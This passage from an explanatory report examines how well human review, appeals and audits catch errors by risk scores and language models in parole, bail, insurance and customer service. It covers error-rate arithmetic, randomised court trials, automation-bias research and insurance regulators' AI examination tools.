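To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus also repeated the calculation assuming that the men refused parole were twice as risky as predicted. Even then, the board could have released 49 percent of applicants instead of 20 percent without raising the arrest rate among those it released. It could also have eliminated racial disparities in release rates while keeping almost all of these gains.

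Even at the same arrest rate, releasing more people leads to more arrests. At the 2015 rate of 33 percent, about seven of 20 people released would be arrested again, compared with about 16 of 49. Some of the extra arrests would only happen earlier, since many of these men eventually leave prison anyway. If the board still released 20 but chose those with the lowest predicted risk, three or four would be arrested under the same cautious assumption. Laqueur and Copus use their algorithm to measure how far the board's decisions are from decisions based on risk, and do not argue that the board should use it.

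A similar study of a language model would need the same kind of outcome data. The Israeli pilot avoids the problem of missing outcomes only because it compares the model with the board and does not measure outcomes at all.

### Consistent answers can be unfair

A model that answers consistently may be repeating a mistake. Louisiana's TIGER score always gives the same result for the same record, but it still kept Calvin Alexander from a hearing because of parole violations decades earlier. If a language model always treats a prisoner's lack of a family home as a sign of danger, 100 runs will all produce the same recommendation against a person who grew up in care.

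Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. In the HCR-20 study, the models agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but all tended to give higher scores than the experts. Developers train them on much of the same text, so they may make the same errors. A parole board that saw three models agree could mistake this for three independent opinions.

Human inconsistency sometimes gives a prisoner another chance, though it is also unfair, since two people with the same record should not get different decisions by luck. In New York, among men the parole board had refused and then heard again by the end of 2015, 24 percent got parole at the second hearing, usually about two years after the first. Some had probably changed, and others may have met a panel that saw the same facts differently. If a model gets a prisoner's case wrong, he will get the same refusal at every hearing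 until his file changes.

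## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's errors, but they miss many and also change some correct outputs. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, judges' bail decisions were about as accurate with a risk score as without one. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. How well review works depends largely on how often the machine is wrong and whether reviewers have the time and freedom to disagree with it.

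### What a person can add

A person can notice facts that the machine never received. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that judges at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, get a police officer's sworn account of the arrest as well as the risk score, and that the defence lawyer sometimes tells them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. Similarly, an insurer's doctor can phone the patient's doctor.

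A person can also listen, as Louisiana's parole board did before it released Alonzo Allen despite his moderate risk score.

Human reviewers can also give reasons that the affected person can dispute, and an employer, court or licensing body can hold the reviewers responsible. Reviewers can provide these benefits even if they are no more accurate than the software. A patient may reasonably prefer a refusal from a doctor who has read her file to an equally accurate one from a program. But a doctor who signs without reading the file can't explain the decision, and holding him responsible for it does little for the patient.

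### How review changes the number of errors

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The table applies this to 10,000 cases with a reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of correct outputs. All the inputs are illustrative.

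| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 |

The same reviewer does good in one case and harm in the other, because a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces errors only if

e > f / (c + f),

which is about 2.4 percent for this reviewer. An agency that replaces its software with a more accurate version could therefore find that a review process that used to help now makes things worse.

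The relevant error rate is the one among the cases that reach the reviewer. In the earlier example of a model that decided 95 percent of coverage requests correctly, 450 of its 1,400 denials were wrong. If the reviewer sees only the denials, e is 32 percent, and review cuts the errors among them from 450 to about 280. (The model's 50 wrong approvals never reach the reviewer.)

How often reviewers overrule the machine is a poor measure of their work, because an agency that only counts the changes can't tell how many were right. In the first row of the table, the reviewer changes 295 outputs, and 200 of those changes are right. In the second row, the reviewer changes 139, and only 40 are right.

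### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others insist that a person keeps discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. His argument runs as follows:

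1. People oversee algorithms poorly. They accept wrong outputs, and when they overrule the algorithm they often make the decision worse.
2. A rule that relies on their oversight therefore leaves most of the harm in place.
3. The rule still reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies adopt systems that they should have repaired or rejected.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a frontline employee who had little control over the system, and not on the agency's leaders or the vendor.

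Green cites evidence that London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. He also cites evidence that US judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green also criticises the *Loomis* decision, which let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. He argues that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to give it to the judge, and if it does, the errors and biases that worried the court affect the sentence too. The argument is good but slightly incomplete, since a score could change the sentence in a few close cases without determining most sentences.

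Rather than leave decisions to machines, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval before using it.

Other researchers' findings cast some doubt on Green's first step. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that judges often overrule risk scores and show little sign of relying on them too much. One study of sentencing found that the scores' influence declined over time. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address predicted little. Green himself mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare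 staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

However, judges who ignore a score avoid automation bias but may not catch the score's errors, and Green's argument covers both failures. The third step of his argument is harder to test. He gives examples of officials who defended a controversial tool by pointing to human oversight, but nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their tools without that defence.

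### Trials with judges and a parole board

#### Dane County

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. A formula then turns these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature.

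*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that the trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Whether judges received the PSA in a case depended on its case number, which a court employee had assigned in sequence, so the allocation was essentially random.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Judges who had not seen the PSA's recommendation made the decision it recommended in 69.9 percent of cases, compared with 75.5 percent for judges who had seen it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers are deferring to a machine.

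The selective labels problem makes accuracy hard to measure here too, but random allocation gets around it. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would be arrested again if released. So if fewer of the people released in one group are arrested, more of those risky defendants must have received bail there. When a wrong release and an unnecessary bail decision count equally, the difference in errors between the groups is

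change in bail decisions + 2 × change in releases followed by arrest.

Suppose judges set bail for 250 of 1,000 defendants in each group, and 150 of the people they release without seeing the score are arrested, compared with 140 of those they release after seeing it. The judges who saw the score set bail for ten more risky defendants. Since they set bail for the same number of people overall, they also set it for ten fewer harmless defendants, and so made 20 fewer errors.

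The real trial found no significant change in the overall error rate, in unnecessary bail or in releases that ended badly, and its estimates were fairly precise. When judges disagreed with the PSA, they were not reliably right to do so.

The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended unnecessary bail more often. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, would also have done worse when the researchers gave it the same facts and asked it to decide as a judge. Newer models might do better. This result supports human review, because the judges improved on the software's recommendations. It gives much less support for using the software, because the judges did equally well without it.

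The version Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025 still used interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, so the final results could differ.

#### Utah

In a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, judges were harsher than the score instead of more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. The judges worked from paper files, without a hearing or a statement from the defendant or a lawyer, so this form of human review lacked one of its main advantages.

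When the PSA favoured release, judges set cash bail about 80 percent of the time if they hadn't seen it and about 72 percent of the time if they had. These decisions made up 52.7 percent of all cases without the PSA and 46.1 percent with it. The PSA had some influence, but judges still rejected most recommendations to release.

Whether the change was an improvement depends on how one weighs the errors. Imai and colleagues vary how heavily bail, a new crime, and the detention of someone who would have done no harm each count against a decision. The more heavily bail counts, the better the decisions made with the PSA look.

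They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, not whether bail would change that outcome. Some people will be arrested again whatever the judge decides, and bail could even make a new arrest more likely for others, perhaps because they lose their jobs while in jail. A judge may therefore be right not to set bail for such a person, even if the score correctly predicted the arrest.

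#### Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania parole board used forecasts from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017), by the criminologist Richard Berk, found that the forecasts did not change the overall release rate but apparently did change which prisoners the board released. On the balance of the evidence, arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes fell.

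This is the most encouraging result for advice from a machine, but the study's design was weaker than Dane County's. Berk used a close approximation to a randomised experiment to study the board's decisions. For later arrests he used regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off. The results may also differ because parole boards have more to gain from a decent forecast than judges who already outperform the PSA, if New York's board was typical in releasing people with little regard to their risk.

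### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The meta-analysis reports Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Combinations of people and machines beat people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

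The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by a g of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

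The error formula gives a rough estimate of how often participants corrected the AI's mistakes and how often they replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. To bring the bird errors down from 27 to 10 percent, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 percent, so they must have replaced at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. If they also corrected 40 percent of its mistakes, they replaced about 20 percent of its correct answers.

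This matters because language models now do better than ordinary employees at a growing number of tasks. A reviewer who is worse at the task than the model, and has only the same information, is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. But the results varied widely, and the experiments tested older systems, mostly outside real workplaces.

The experiments may also underestimate what practised reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers that supplied the 106 experiments. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 told participants the right answers in at least some conditions, so most gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

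Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when there were explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). They did better when there was also feedback (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values for this second estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

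If Berger and colleagues are right, ordinary office work is a poor way to learn. An insurance reviewer who approves a wrong denial usually hears nothing about it unless the patient appeals and someone tells the reviewer the result.

### People checking language models

Experiments with language models have found the same tendency to accept wrong answers. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. If the gap came only from the three altered cases, they averaged about 23 points lower on each. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

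Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also in 2025, had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model added an explanation, participants relied more on its answer, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Evidence from real workplaces is less informative about how often reviewers catch errors. Alibaba's human agents did not use the language model's suggestions in most of their chats, while physicians using Abridge kept most of the text it drafted. Without a count of how many drafts were wrong, it is impossible to know what share of the errors people caught. None of the insurers or probation services described earlier appears to have published that figure for its own reviewers.

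### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a probation officer doesn't notice that a summary leaves out a threat. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a claims reviewer signs a denial despite the therapist's notes.

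A reviewer can't catch errors in files she doesn't have time to open. If she opens a quarter of the files and catches 80 percent of the errors in those, then c, the share of all errors she catches, is 20 percent. A quota of 60 files in an eight-hour day leaves eight minutes for each, which is too little time to read 200 pages of medical notes. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim.

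**Rare errors.** People are more likely to miss things that they seldom see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. The earlier arithmetic therefore underestimates the share of an accurate machine's errors that reviewers miss, because c probably falls as e falls.

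Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

**Fluent explanations.** Policymakers often ask for explanations so that reviewers can check the machine. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. Language models make this problem worse because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any conclusion.

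A machine can also change what reviewers pay attention to. Green describes simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to weigh risk more heavily than other considerations. The score may have been accurate, and the participants may not have noticed its effect.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer reduces automation bias. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people, along with a delay and a button that people had to press to see the advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

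Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Judging first can therefore lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs as well as catch more errors, and it will do more good where the machine makes many mistakes.

An agency could go further and have the machine and a person judge each case separately, then call in a second person only when they disagree. Suppose the machine gets 5 percent of 10,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, each person gets 10 percent wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The machine and the first person make the same mistake in 50 cases, which nobody catches. They disagree in 1,400, and the second person gets 140 of those wrong, so 190 errors remain instead of the machine's original 500. Real results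 would be worse, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too.

Planting errors can help reviewers catch rare ones. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into some X-rays to keep screeners alert and record who notices. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. An insurer could plant invented claims with known errors, as long as nobody's real coverage depends on them.

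Planting errors also lets an employer measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which it would otherwise have to guess. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a denial letter with the wrong patient's name may still miss a misread scan.

Showing the source passage next to each statement makes checking quicker, and Kim's experiment suggests that sources make people less likely to accept wrong answers. In Daniel's case, an officer who saw his words beside "Daniel reported drinking last week" would have spotted the mistake at once. But reviewers can't use these passages to find what a summary leaves out, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the summary for the software to link to a source.

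Warnings and training have been less effective. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The trained doctors in Qazi's study still followed bad advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the machine only the parts of a task it clearly does better than a person, instead of having it produce a complete decision for a person to approve. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to be strong evidence.

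### When review is more than a signature

In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Jennifer Knight describes how review can become a formality. The software queues thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve them as a batch. The system then records a name and a time for every case. Knight offers no data and writes for a company that sells claims software, but the arrangement she describes would produce perfect records of human review with a c close to zero for most cases.

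Reviewers need enough time to read whatever could show that the machine is wrong. An employer can estimate how much by timing a few experienced people as they review files without a quota. If the budget allows only a fraction of that time, it's better to review fewer cases properly than to sign all of them.

Reviewers need information that the machine didn't produce. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary can check whether its recommendation follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is true. She needs the original notes, the rule that applies and, where possible, a way to contact the patient, customer or prisoner.

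Competence means being able to do better than the machine on the cases that reach the reviewer. The bird experiment and the judges who beat the algorithm suggest that people can when they know the subject well or use facts that the software lacks. A general job title doesn't guarantee either. An eye doctor who reviews a request for spinal surgery may be less able than the software to judge it.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the machine in either direction, and a practical way to use it. UnitedHealth's care coordinators can only approve a stay, which protects patients from a wrongful denial at that step, and Louisiana's parole board can't overrule a moderate TIGER score. Authority is also of little use if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page justification and a supervisor's approval.

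Finally, reviewers must not suffer for disagreeing with the machine, as the plaintiffs in the Lokken case say UnitedHealth's employees did. Fear of blame can also discourage disagreement. If a parole board releases a man despite a high risk score and he commits a crime, people will ask why it ignored the warning, but few will question a refusal that followed the score. An agency can reduce this pressure by checking decisions that agree with the machine as closely as those that don't.

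## What can appeals and audits find that case-by-case review misses?

Appeals can bring in facts that nobody put in the file, and audits can find patterns that show up only across hundreds of files. A reviewer who checks one case at a time will usually miss both. But appeals depend on the affected person, and most people don't appeal. In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests in Medicare Advantage and less than 1 percent of denied claims in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. Audits don't depend on complaints, but few organisations publish audits that re-examine individual decisions.

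### What an appeal needs

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. A patient usually gets a denial letter, but no one sends a notice to a tenant whom a landlord turned away on the MyCity chatbot's advice.

The notice also has to give a reason specific enough for the patient to know which document to send, such as "your records show no physical therapy since March" rather than "not medically necessary."

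To appeal, a patient also needs a deadline she can meet. When Medicare coverage of a stay in a skilled nursing facility is about to end, the patient generally gets two days' notice and must ask for a fast review by noon on the day before coverage ends. Someone recovering from a stroke may miss that deadline if no relative can make the call.

Someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal, and that person needs the original records. If the new reviewer reads the same machine-written summary, or the insurer runs the same model again, the appeal may repeat the original mistake and be taken for independent confirmation.

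Customers have the weakest means of appeal. Outside a few regulated areas such as card disputes, they usually have no legal right to make a company reconsider what its chatbot said. They can complain to the company, then go to a regulator or, as Moffatt did, a small-claims tribunal.

Policyholders have more formal rights. Someone with a marketplace plan has 180 days to appeal to the insurer, which must use a different decision-maker. If the insurer still refuses, she can file separately for an external review of certain kinds of claim, and the result binds the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to appeal twice.

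The rules for appealing a parole decision vary by jurisdiction. A prisoner in England and Wales has 21 days to ask the Parole Board to reconsider a refusal, and must argue that it was irrational, procedurally unfair or wrong in law. An error in a probation summary may be hard to challenge on those grounds if the board acted sensibly on what it had read. In Louisiana, a prisoner whose TIGER score keeps him from a hearing has no board decision to appeal.

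### How many denials do people appeal?

The latest figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

| | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the insurer refused | Requests for approval before treatment | In-network claims after treatment |
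| Denials in 2024 | 4.1 million (7.7%) | About 85 million (19%) |
| Share appealed to the insurer | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, fully or partly | 80.7% | 34% (37% on the raw counts) |

Neither set of figures shows whether software was involved in the denials. The success rates also aren't comparable, because the disputes are different. Insurers use prior authorization largely to judge whether a patient needs the care, but only 5 percent of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for in-network denials were about medical necessity. Another 25 percent were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A doctor's office can fix such problems by filing a new claim, but the original still counts as denied, so the 0.3 percent figure exaggerates how many people gave up.

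Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 9 percent of all their denials (0.115 × 0.807), or roughly 380,000. By the formula used earlier for nH Predict, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent. Even 9 percent may be too high, since KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the right documents.

The share of appeals that succeeded varied by insurer, from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. A regulator choosing whose denials to audit could reasonably start with Centene, though its higher rate doesn't prove that its reviewers made more mistakes.

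People don't necessarily appeal where they are most likely to win. In traditional Medicare in 2022, they appealed only 1.5 percent of refusals for certain medical equipment and supplies, and 63.9 percent of those appeals succeeded. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 percent of refusals and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. Perhaps ambulance companies, which carry the same patients repeatedly, appeal routinely.

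External appeals are much rarer than first appeals. HealthCare.gov customers filed at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about one for every 14,500 denials. Medicare Advantage insurers don't yet report denials and appeals by type of service, so outsiders can't tell whether the problems involve, say, nursing stays or scans. The government is piloting more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

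### Why most people don't appeal

Many people don't know they can appeal an insurance denial. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent weren't sure. Awareness was lower among marketplace customers (34 percent) than among people on Medicare (58 percent). Of the insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance in the past year, only one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

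The Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, published a survey in 2024 that asked people why they hadn't challenged medical bills they thought were wrong. The most common reason was again that they didn't know they could, particularly among younger people and those with low incomes. Appeals are therefore a poor way to compare how an insurer treats different groups. If poorer patients get twice as many wrong denials but appeal half as often, the two groups will file about the same number of well-founded appeals, and the insurer may conclude that it treats them equally.

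Who files the appeal probably matters too. People appealed 19.9 percent of denials at CVS Health and 1.6 percent at Kaiser. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so the doctors who would normally help patients appeal may have less reason to fight the insurer.

### How an error audit works

Imagine an insurer that wants to know how often its model was wrong in 100,000 decisions.

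1. The auditor lists every decision, including approvals, and has a computer pick 400 at random. An employee asked for "typical" files might leave out the messy ones.
2. Two qualified people decide each case from the original records, without seeing the machine's answer. If they saw it, automation bias could affect the audit as well.
3. The auditor compares their answers with the machine's. Both people disagree with it in 14 cases, one person alone disagrees in 10, and the other alone in 12.
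4. A third person settles those 22 disputed cases, again without knowing which answer was the machine's, and finds it wrong in six. That makes 20 errors in 400 cases, or 5 percent.
5. The auditor works out the margin of error. With an error rate p in a sample of n cases, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.021.

The true rate is therefore probably between 3 and 7 percent. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, so a sample of 400 cases would work almost as well for ten million decisions.

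The reviewers' disagreement adds a separate uncertainty. They reached the same answer in 94.5 percent of cases, but most cases were easy. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.945 − 0.883)/(1 − 0.883) ≈ 0.53.

This level of agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect. The audit could have found from 14 to 36 errors, or 3.5 to 9 percent, depending on how the third person settled the disputed cases. That range is wider than the sampling margin, so an audit report that gives only the margin will overstate its certainty.

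An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true rate were 1 percent, a random sample of 300 cases would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. (The usual shortcut is 3/n.)

Comparing groups takes more cases. If the 400 cases include 200 people from each of two groups, with six errors in one and 14 in the other, the error rates are 3 and 7 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so the four-point gap could be due to chance. With 800 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 2 points.

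The auditor may also need to sample denials separately. If 14 percent of decisions are denials, a random sample of 400 decisions will contain only about 56 denials, too few for a good estimate of their error rate. The auditor can instead draw 200 denials and 200 approvals, then weight their error rates by 14 and 86 percent to calculate the overall error rate.

Summaries need a different procedure because an auditor has to read a summary to judge it. The auditor can listen to the recording and write down what the record should contain before reading the summary. Comparing the two can reveal omissions, such as the phone call missing from Daniel's case notes.

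### Two audits that found what individual review missed

The 13 percent figure mentioned earlier comes from an audit of this kind by the US health department's inspector general. The auditors drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019, and had coding experts and physicians re-examine them. The sample gave a much more precise error rate than that year's appeals did. Its margin of error is roughly 4 points, while KFF's appeals figures are consistent with any share of wrong denials from about 6 to 99 percent. However, the reviewers knew that every request in the sample had been denied, and the audit didn't look for wrong approvals.

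In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a risk score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with chronic illness. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software used predicted costs as a stand-in for need, and less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A doctor reviewing one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the disparity, because each score looked plausible by itself.

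### What an organisation has to keep

An auditor can re-examine a decision only if the organisation kept enough of it. For a language model, that means:

- the input, including any documents that retrieval added
- the version and settings of the model
- the instructions the company gave it
- the output in its original words, and any action the model took
- what the human reviewer changed, and why

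Running the model again later is no substitute for a record of the original decision, because the answer may differ and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the decision. The reviewer's reason for changing a decision matters because the change could mean that the model was wrong, that new records arrived, or that the reviewer made a mistake.

Written evidence of human review seems to be scarce in insurance. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, told state regulators that companies should log an AI agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and should be able to show a case in which a person challenged or changed a result. According to the minutes (NAIC, 2026), the answer he hears most consistently is that a human is in the loop, but he hears it mostly in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

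Some companies may not know they have AI to audit. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns banks that a vendor may have added AI in a routine update, so even if a bank says it uses no AI, state examiners may ask for vendor lists and records of recent platform changes.

Keeping every record is risky, because recordings of medical and probation meetings are sensitive and can leak. An agency could keep full records until the time for appeals has passed, then delete all but a random sample and the contested cases. It would have to keep parole records for a long time, since a board may read the report years later.

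### Why audits go out of date

An audit measures one version of a system over one period. If an update fixes 15 of the 20 errors in the earlier example and introduces 15 new ones, the error rate is still 5 percent, but most of the people getting wrong answers are different. Reviewers who have learned where the old version failed will be checking for errors that have mostly been fixed.

A company can rerun the 400 audited cases after every update and compare the results, which takes little work. The company also needs to test some new cases, because patients, products and policies change, and because developers who keep testing on the same cases may fix only those.

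Results can change even when the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models did 59 percent better on simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, without retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. An insurer that rewrites the instructions, replaces the policy documents or gives the model a new tool should assume that the model's old error rate no longer holds.

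### What regulators examine

US state insurance regulators have spent more than a year developing a common set of questions, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs that AI, its high-risk systems, and those systems' data, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026. Some built the questions into examinations and others sent them as a questionnaire, but in July NAIC (2026) recorded that some states had not yet sent any questions. Regulators don't have to use the supplement, as Iowa's commissioner said in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

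The working group planned to vote on version 7.0 at its 14–17 November 2026 meeting. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners would consider whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that the review works, for instance by how often reviewers override the tool. They could also ask which changes to a model trigger a new round of testing. These are good questions, but planted errors or a blind sample would test the review better than an override rate.

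Version 7.0 also lets regulators leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that insurers' rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. That makes sense for a pricing formula, but much less for a system like Cigna's PxDx, which selects the claims that go to a doctor for denial and has nothing to do with rates. The exclusion is optional, so a state could still ask about such systems. After the industry objected, the working group dropped a question about testing for proxies, data such as a postcode that can stand in for race.

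The Supplement mostly collects information about how insurers manage AI. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, said regulators mainly want to "get smart about how insurers are using AI". Examiners count wrong decisions in ordinary market conduct examinations, where they pull samples of claim files. The commissioners' handbook for these examinations treats an error rate above 7 percent in claims as a sign of a general business practice. The two methods would work well together if examiners drew their samples from claims that the AI had handled. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* explains that the pilot states are relying on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential, so the public may not see the results.

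In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that Dutch government agencies used, and six failed its basic requirements. The problems included poor control over performance and possible bias.

An audit can also miss a fault by checking the wrong thing. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and criticised how it treated people, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held. The software was applying its averaging rule correctly, but the rule was unlawful, and no sample of correctly averaged debts would have revealed that.

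### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, which has an entry on Cursor's bot, relies mainly on news reports that people submit. The OECD runs a similar monitor that searches news articles automatically. A case gets in only if somebody noticed the error, knew software was involved and interested a journalist. Failures that are funny or that happen to programmers are much more likely to be included than a line missing from a prisoner's file.

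The databases' totals therefore can't serve as error rates. A rise from one year to the next could mean that AI is failing more often, that more people use it, or that reporters have become more interested. The databases are more useful as a source of test cases. A company about to launch a support bot could read the entries on Air Canada and Cursor, then ask its own bot about refunds and login limits.

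### From one error to everyone affected

A successful appeal usually helps only the person who made it. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt's averaging, for example, did not stop the notices to other people. Each confirmed error should prompt a search for others with the same cause.

An airline's chatbot might find an old policy page and promise a refund that the airline doesn't give. The airline would then remove the page, work out when the chatbot could have used it, and search the chat logs from that period for questions about refunds. Employees would read the matches. Some customers will have got the right answer by luck, which makes the search harder than it would be with a fixed rule, where there would be no such exceptions.

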